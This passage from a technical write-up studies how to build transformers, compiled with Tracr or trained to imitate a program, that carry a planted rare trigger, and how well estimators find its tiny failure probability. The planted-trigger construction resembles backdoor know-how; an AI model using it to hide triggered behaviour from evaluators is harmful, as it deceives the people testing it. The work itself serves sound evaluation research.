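For such categories, Tracr builds the perceptrons as exact lookup tables, whereas its blocks for continuous numbers are piecewise linear approximations. Attention is slightly inexact because a head always gives some weight to the positions it should ignore. With Tracr's default settings, that weight is at most about 2 × 10⁻²² per position, far too little to turn a "no" into a "yes". The compiled network therefore gives the program's answer on all 100³⁰ possible inputs, which can be established by checking each table but not by sampling. This means the network has the same failure probability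 as the automaton.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that RASP programs return one definite output rather than a probability for every possible next token. Such programs suit tests that always take the top-ranked token, but not tests on sampled text.

Compiled weights also look very different from trained ones. Most compiled weights are zero, and every variable has its own reserved dimensions, whereas trained networks probably store many features in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a compression of these dimensions. A compressed sorting network reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its internal values showed that it now represented one variable differently. Nearly perfect accuracy is also not enough here, because an error rate of one in 10,000 is more than three times the trigger's probability.

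### Training a network to follow the rule

The alternative is to train an ordinary transformer until it behaves like the program. The danger is that the network may miss some triggers and may also fire on other inputs. If p is the designed probability, m the share of triggered inputs that it misses and f the share of other inputs on which it fires, the network's own failure probability is

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

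An f of one in a million raises the probability by less than 4% for the trigger above, but makes it a thousand times too high for a rule with p = 10⁻⁹.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on how closely training can match a program. They trained 85 transformers to reproduce Tracr programs, including the internal steps, and one to reproduce a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. They trained the 16 main models until they passed every validation check, including checks that replaced internal values with those from another input. The trained weights were also distributed much more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's are.

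The agreement is impressive, but the validation sets had only 4,000 to 24,000 random inputs. If 24,000 inputs show no disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, more than four times the trigger's probability. A random set of that size would also contain no trigger about half the time, so a network that never fired could pass validation. Gupta and colleagues add that their training keeps the unused parts of the network from affecting the output on the task's inputs, but not necessarily on others.

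A tester who knows the planted rule can use fewer inputs by measuring m and f separately. If the network fires on all of 300 random inputs with the trigger inserted, m is at most about 1%. If it never fires on 11 million inputs without the trigger, f is at most 1% of p. Crude Monte Carlo would need 357 million inputs for a 1% error, so knowing the rule reduces the number of inputs by a factor of about 30 if the network follows the rule that closely.

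The most likely false alarms are on near misses, such as A and B followed by a token similar to C. Inputs with exactly two of the three tokens in place are about 300 times as common as the trigger itself. A network that fires on one in 300 of them has about twice the designed failure probability, so the tester should sample these inputs heavily. This sampling gives an estimate of the failure probability with an error bar, as with any trained network.

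### Do simple weights make the test too easy?

An estimator that reads weights could score well on compiled networks by recovering the program and running the automaton, a method that is useless on trained networks. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) shows that recovering the program is realistic. A model trained to write out programs from Tracr weights reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its answers were functionally equivalent to the original.

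One defence of such tests is that these estimators are meant to work out what a network does. Lindner and colleagues take a middle position, treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar. They suggest rotating the internal dimensions to hide the structure. In Tracr's design, this changes the network's outputs only by rounding, so the exact answer still holds. But they note that some methods may depend on features that only real models have, so even failure on a compiled network isn't conclusive.

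QLD and activation splitting could fail in this way. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains 1.8 triggers on average, or 0.002 for the version with p = 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. If the sample contains no trigger, the activation that signals one never varies, so these methods have nothing to extrapolate from and would probably return zero, even though the probability is easy to find from the network's weights.

The designer can change this by making the output score rise with partial matches, so that A alone counts a little and A followed by B counts more. Splitting over the input text then estimates three probabilities of roughly 0.25, 0.011 and 0.01. If the draws were independent, about 57,000 would give a 10% error, compared with 3.6 million for crude Monte Carlo. Without credit for partial matches, splitting doesn't reduce the number of draws needed. The failure probability is 2.79997 × 10⁻⁵ in both versions,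 so the choice of score alone can decide which estimator needs fewer draws. Finding out which choice is realistic requires testing trained networks.
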